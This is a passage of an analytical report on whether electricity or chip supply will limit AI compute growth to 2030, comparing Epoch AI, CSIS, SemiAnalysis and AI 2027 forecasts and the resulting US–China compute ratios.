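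Power would begin to limit China once new chips needed more than the 10 to 50 gigawatts of spare capacity it gains each year. Chips would need that much power at an output of 3.4 million to 17 million H100-equivalents a year, or 3 to 15 times the 2026 level. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million in 2028. Power could become a constraint in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million. Those chips would need 35 to 53 gigawatts if they were no more efficient than assumed here.

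China would have several years to prepare. The government plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, a third of it from sources other than renewables (The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It also wants 300 gigawatts of batteries and other new storage by 2030 (World Journal's *十五五算力需求飆升 中國料年增3個上海用電量*). If Goldman's projection is right, the 110 to 140 gigawatts left after reserves could run roughly 37 to 48 million H100-equivalents. A shortage would probably appear first in the eastern provinces, where supply is already tight during summer peaks and services that need quick responses have to run.

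## How compute forecasts change with the constraint

A forecast of AI compute multiplies a physical quantity by the rate at which chips improve. The binding constraint determines which quantity belongs in the calculation:

| Binding constraint | New compute in a year |
|---|---|
| Power | gigawatts of newly powered sites × compute per gigawatt |
| Chips | wafers or HBM available for AI × compute per wafer or per unit of HBM |

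The two rules favour different chips. A chip that uses extra silicon to save electricity adds compute when power is short but reduces it when wafers are short. The rules also give different growth rates, and a small difference in yearly growth compounds into a large difference in compute by 2030.

### Twofold or threefold growth

SemiAnalysis forecasts that annual American data-centre additions will rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, or about 41% a year. If each gigawatt of new chips also provides 40% more compute than a year earlier, the compute added each year grows by a factor of 1.41 × 1.4, so it roughly doubles annually.

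Growth in new compute depends on how fast compute per watt improves. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from an American electricity research institute, assumes gains of 33% to 52% a year. At that rate, new compute would grow 1.9 to 2.1 times. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute at the largest data centres has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and their power every ten, so their compute per watt has risen about 43% a year, near the middle of EPRI's range. If efficiency improved only about 20% a year, as it did between the H100 and Blackwell, new compute would grow 1.7 times.

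CNAS says chip output has grown more than threefold a year, and Epoch AI finds that the total stock of computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But that period includes 2023, when the boom after ChatGPT's release raised capacity additions about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is the fairer number to compare with the power limit. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

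| Growth in new compute | Basis | Increase over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times a year | Power limit, 20% efficiency gains | 8 times |
| 2 times a year | Power limit, 40% efficiency gains | 15 times |
| 2.5 times a year | World chip sales since 2024 | 39 times |
| 3 times a year | CNAS's minimum for chip output | 81 times |

SemiAnalysis's gigawatt figures cover only the United States and include data centres not used for AI. Including those data centres makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) cites forecasts that imply growth of about 3 to 4.5 gigawatts a year in ordinary data centres, and subtracting this raises the growth of American AI compute only from 1.98 to 2.03 times a year. Because the figures cover only the United States, the table compares American sites with chips for the whole world. If the American share of computing falls from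 60% to 55%, as Morgan Stanley expects, chip deliveries to the United States will grow slightly more slowly than world sales.

Counting compute in H100-equivalents also misses some growth. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

The computing power of the AI chips produced each year probably can't keep growing 2.5 times a year until 2030. Chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which would draw roughly 15 gigawatts at Blackwell's efficiency. If computing power per watt improves 40% a year, sustaining that growth would require about 270 gigawatts of new chips in 2030. That exceeds Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year, which assumes that every EUV machine is used to make AI chips.

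If half the machines were used for AI, output could reach 100 gigawatts, and growth would average about twofold a year over the five years. If new compute kept growing 2.5 times a year through 2027, that would leave room for growth of only about 1.8 times a year afterward. By the end of the decade, chips might therefore hold growth below the twofold rate that SemiAnalysis's forecast of American sites allows.

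### Epoch AI's four limits on a training run

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked a narrower question, which was how large a single training run could be in 2030. At the time, the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Continuing that trend would produce a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 used. Epoch AI estimated separately how large a run each of four inputs would allow:

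| Input | Largest run in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 to 100,000 | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer, spread over several American sites |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million | Text, images, video and audio available for training |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million | Training steps that have to happen one after another |

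Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit calculation to double that efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expected American data centres to have 90 gigawatts of power by 2030, about 30 of them for AI. The company with the most might control a third of that AI capacity and give 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, to one training run. Epoch AI therefore considered the training run it was assessing feasible, but concluded that power would probably be the first limit on anything larger, followed by chips.

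Power has grown much faster than the study expected. The United States probably had about 22 gigawatts of AI compute at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 21 gigawatts of new data centres in 2026, so the country should pass the study's 30 gigawatts about four years early. The forecasts Epoch AI prepared for EPRI's paper were also too low. In August 2025 the paper put American AI capacity at 5 gigawatts, rising to more than 50 by 2030. The 5-gigawatt estimate assumed that the country had half the world's capacity, but half of the 30 gigawatts of chips sold by the end of 2025 is 15. Chips that buyers had not yet installed explain some of the gap.

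The order of the constraints has also changed, at least for now. In 2026, wafers and memory limit compute more than electricity does. This does not refute the 2024 study, which estimated the largest possible training run in 2030 rather than total compute in 2026. The study also forecast that a company willing to pay for gas or solar plants could get far more power within three to five years of deciding to. Developers of on-site plants are now trying to do roughly that.

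Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, still finds that the growth of compute, investment and energy could continue to 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and changes in investor sentiment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason that involves neither chips nor energy. Investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars will spend in steps and check the returns before each one, and larger projects take longer to produce anything sellable.

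### A forecast that starts from spending

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* bases its forecast on investment rather than chips or power. It extends recent investment trends and divides the spending by the expected price of an H100-equivalent, which falls 48% a year. It then uses the falling power needs of new chips to calculate the electricity required. In its three scenarios, the current boom lasts two years, five years, or eight or more.

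In the longest boom, American companies' purchases grow about 1.95 times a year, from 2.9 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to 159 million in 2030. Gross power additions rise from 3 to 39 gigawatts a year. After subtracting the chips that wear out, total demand reaches 84 gigawatts in 2030. SemiAnalysis expects developers to add 84 gigawatts in 2030 alone.

CSIS then checked whether each input could support this growth:

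- Interest and depreciation would rise from about $30 billion a year to $430 billion, compared with $7.3 trillion for all American businesses in 2030. CSIS considered this manageable.
- Chips would take 15% to 50% of TSMC's expected output. CSIS considered this plausible, with other customers paying more or using older processes.
- Electricity demand would grow by as much as Texas uses at its peak. CSIS considered this the most serious obstacle.

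The chip check was too lenient because it tested only TSMC's wafers and left out memory. The financial check is also out of date. The scenario assumed cumulative spending of $2.35 trillion by 2030, but Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by June, the capital spending of the five largest American cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to cover the difference, but only up to a limit.

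Chips and power have both grown faster than in CSIS's most aggressive scenario. In that scenario, American companies would buy about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Patel's estimate of 20 gigawatts corresponds to about 17 million.

### Why one training run can outgrow the total

The second *International AI Safety Report* judged that neither chips nor electricity was likely to stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. Runs can grow even during a shortage because each one uses a small part of the world's compute:

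compute in a run = world stock × developer's share × part of that share used for the run × length of the run

A shortage of chips or power slows only the first term directly. The other three can keep rising for some years.

As of August 2025, the most power-intensive known training runs were for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. They used at least 100,000 H100s, or about 0.5% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of that year. EPRI expects the largest runs to need more than 4 gigawatts each by 2030, about 5% of what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add that year. The difficulty is supplying that much power in one area. Developers have synchronised training across sites 15 to 50 miles apart, which helps when one local grid can't supply the whole run.

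The leading developers' shares of the world's compute are rising too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock has roughly tripled. Much of the remaining compute goes to recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and other uses, and the leading developers can outbid the current users for it.

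Each developer can also move chips between uses. In 2025, AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for customers, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu, two Epoch AI researchers, point out that before the final training run, companies also use compute to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A company can make its next final run larger by doing less of this work, although running fewer experiments may make the model worse.

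The leading developers cannot outgrow the world's total compute indefinitely. If the top two start with 20% of it and grow a third faster than the total, their share will double in about two and a half years and exceed 80% in five. Their growth would then have to match the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch AI expects growth to slow rather than stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

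### Compute in AI 2027 and later forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its supplement, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, treats chips as the constraint. It projects that chip efficiency will grow 35% a year and the total area of AI chips 65% a year. Together, these increase the stock of AI compute about 2.25 times a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The leading company's share of the stock also grows 1.5 times a year, so its compute grows 3.4 times a year.

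Dean has been close on the amount of compute but wrong about what would limit it. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million were sold. For 2026 he projected production of 25 million, but Epoch AI expects about 23 million from Nvidia alone. He thought packaging and HBM would limit production through 2027 and that wafers were "very unlikely" to do so, because he reasoned that AI would use at most 40% of TSMC's five- and three-nanometre capacity by then. But AI chips moved to the three-nanometre process and used almost 60% of it in 2026, though their share of the two processes combined may still be lower.

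His treatment of power is weaker. He projected 15 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2025, half of Epoch AI's 30, and about 60 gigawatts in 2027, including 50 in the United States. If new chips become 40% more efficient each year from Blackwell's level, his 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 85 gigawatts. He also compared the 50 gigawatts with total American generating capacity, but the resulting share, about 3.5%, is a poor guide to whether sites can open, because the grid has almost no headroom.

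Dean expected wafers to become the constraint after 2027 and to reduce growth in chip production from 65% a year to about 25%. With efficiency gains of 35% a year, new compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This is close to the factor of 1.8 that Patel's EUV estimate allows after a fast start, although the two arguments use different data.

The group's later forecasts assume slower growth in compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a leading developer's coding much faster and runs in many copies, from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower growth in the leading project's compute and workforce accounts for about one year of this five-year delay. The forecasters say that chip production, investment, recruitment or energy could slow growth, and their date does not depend on which one does.

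### How much slower compute would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the delay directly using the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

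Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find over time.
3. If compute for training and experiments grows at a steady rate, the time horizon therefore does too, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

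They tested one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

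They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Compared with the old trend, AI that can do one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

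The same rule shows how much depends on the constraint. For OpenAI, compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate, so a doubling of one corresponds to a doubling of the other. Going from tasks of two and a half hours to tasks of a working month takes six doublings:

| Growth in a developer's compute | Time horizon doubles every | Six doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year (past trend) | 7 months | 3.5 years |
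| 2.5 times a year (recent chip sales) | 9 months | 4.5 years |
| 2 times a year (power limit) | 12 months | 6 years |

If the constraint slowed the leading developers as much as everyone else, a power limit would therefore cause a delay of two and a half years and a chip limit a delay of one year. But those developers can at first take a larger share of the world's compute, so the actual delay would probably start later and be shorter by any given date.

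The rule has two weaknesses. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more compute. It also uses a seven-month doubling time, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the recent doubling time at about four months. The shorter time may be due to companies greatly expanding one kind of training that they can't keep expanding. If the faster pace continued, developers would reach the one-month milestone before most of the slowdown in compute.

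*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long agreements to restrain AI can last, assumes that the pace of AI progress depends on the amount of research compute rather than on how fast it grows. Quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace. More capable AI also speeds up research. In the paper's central case, compute doubles every six months and AI surpasses human scientists in every field after about 18 months. If compute doubled once a year instead, the same equations would give about 22 months, assuming research kept the same share of compute.

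Reasonable assumptions can lead to a delay of four months or one of seven years. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a period when AI is already doing much of the research, so progress would continue even if compute stopped growing. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, progress would eventually slow to almost nothing. Nobody has measured how AI research proceeds when a developer's compute stops growing, so it is unclear which estimate is closer. Delays could be longer if companies also run out of other inputs. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, about when natural text runs out. It suggests that progress comparable to what has been made since ChatGPT might then take 20 to 25 years.

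### The ratio between the United States and China

The United States will add about 17 million H100-equivalents in 2026, at Patel's 20 gigawatts, and Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million, a ratio of roughly 15 to 1. The ratio in later years depends on what limits each country. The figures for 2028 below use these assumptions:

- If chips limit the United States, its additions grow 2.5 times a year. If power does, they double.
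- If chips limit China, Huawei depends on Chinese memory and makes 80% of the country's accelerators, which gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents from all designers.
- If power limits China, data centres use all of the 10 to 50 gigawatts of spare capacity that it gains each year, with chips that need 2.5 times as much power as Blackwell for the same compute.

| Limit in the United States | Limit in China | New American compute (millions) | New Chinese compute (millions) | Ratio |
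|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips | 106 | 1.7 | 62 to 1 |
| Power | Chips | 67 | 1.7 | 39 to 1 |
| Chips | Power | 106 | 3.4 to 17 | 31 to 1, down to 6 to 1 |
| Power | Power | 67 | 3.4 to 17 | 20 to 1, down to 4 to 1 |

Only the first two rows are likely for 2028, because the others require China to obtain 2 to 10 times as many chips as its own factories are expected to provide. The first two differ by an American power shortage, which reduces the ratio by more than a third but still leaves it far higher than in 2026. If smuggling or licensed sales gave China another 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028, the ratio would halve, whether chips or electricity were scarce in the United States. The ratio is therefore more sensitive to the enforcement of export controls than to the American electricity supply.

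In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expected a much smaller gap. It estimated that the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected this five-to-one ratio to last through 2027. It counted all the chips in use rather than one year's additions, and assumed that smuggling would remain as successful as before. By the same measure, the ratio was already about seven or eight to one at the end of 2025. With no further chip imports by China, it would reach roughly 23 to 1 by the end of 2028 if power limited the United States, and 31 to 1 if chips did.

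Data centres abroad complicate the comparison for both countries. If power limited the United States in 2028, chipmakers would have about 39 million H100-equivalents that American sites could not power. These chips would need about 23 gigawatts, and American companies could install some of them abroad. If the companies found 14 gigawatts of sites there, the amount that Morgan Stanley thinks could move to Asia by 2030, they would control about 90 million H100-equivalents of new compute instead of 67 million, or about 53 times Chinese production instead of 39 times. An American power shortage would then reduce the compute in the United States much more than the compute that American companies control.

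Chinese companies gain even more from foreign sites, relative to their compute at home. One gigawatt of 2028 chips would provide about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as much as all of China's factories would make that year. Dean assumed that Chinese users had about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China's largest companies, mostly through Malaysia and Singapore. The American rental rule of November 2026 could end much of this access, but if even a few gigawatts remained available, the ratio of American to Chinese compute use would fall from 39:1 to about 10:1.

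A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much a single project has. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's chips and puts two-thirds of them into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total. The United States has five times as much compute as China, but its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's project. With a national advantage of 23 to 1, China could not close the gap this way, because even a project that used every chip in China would have less compute than an American company with 10% of its country's total.
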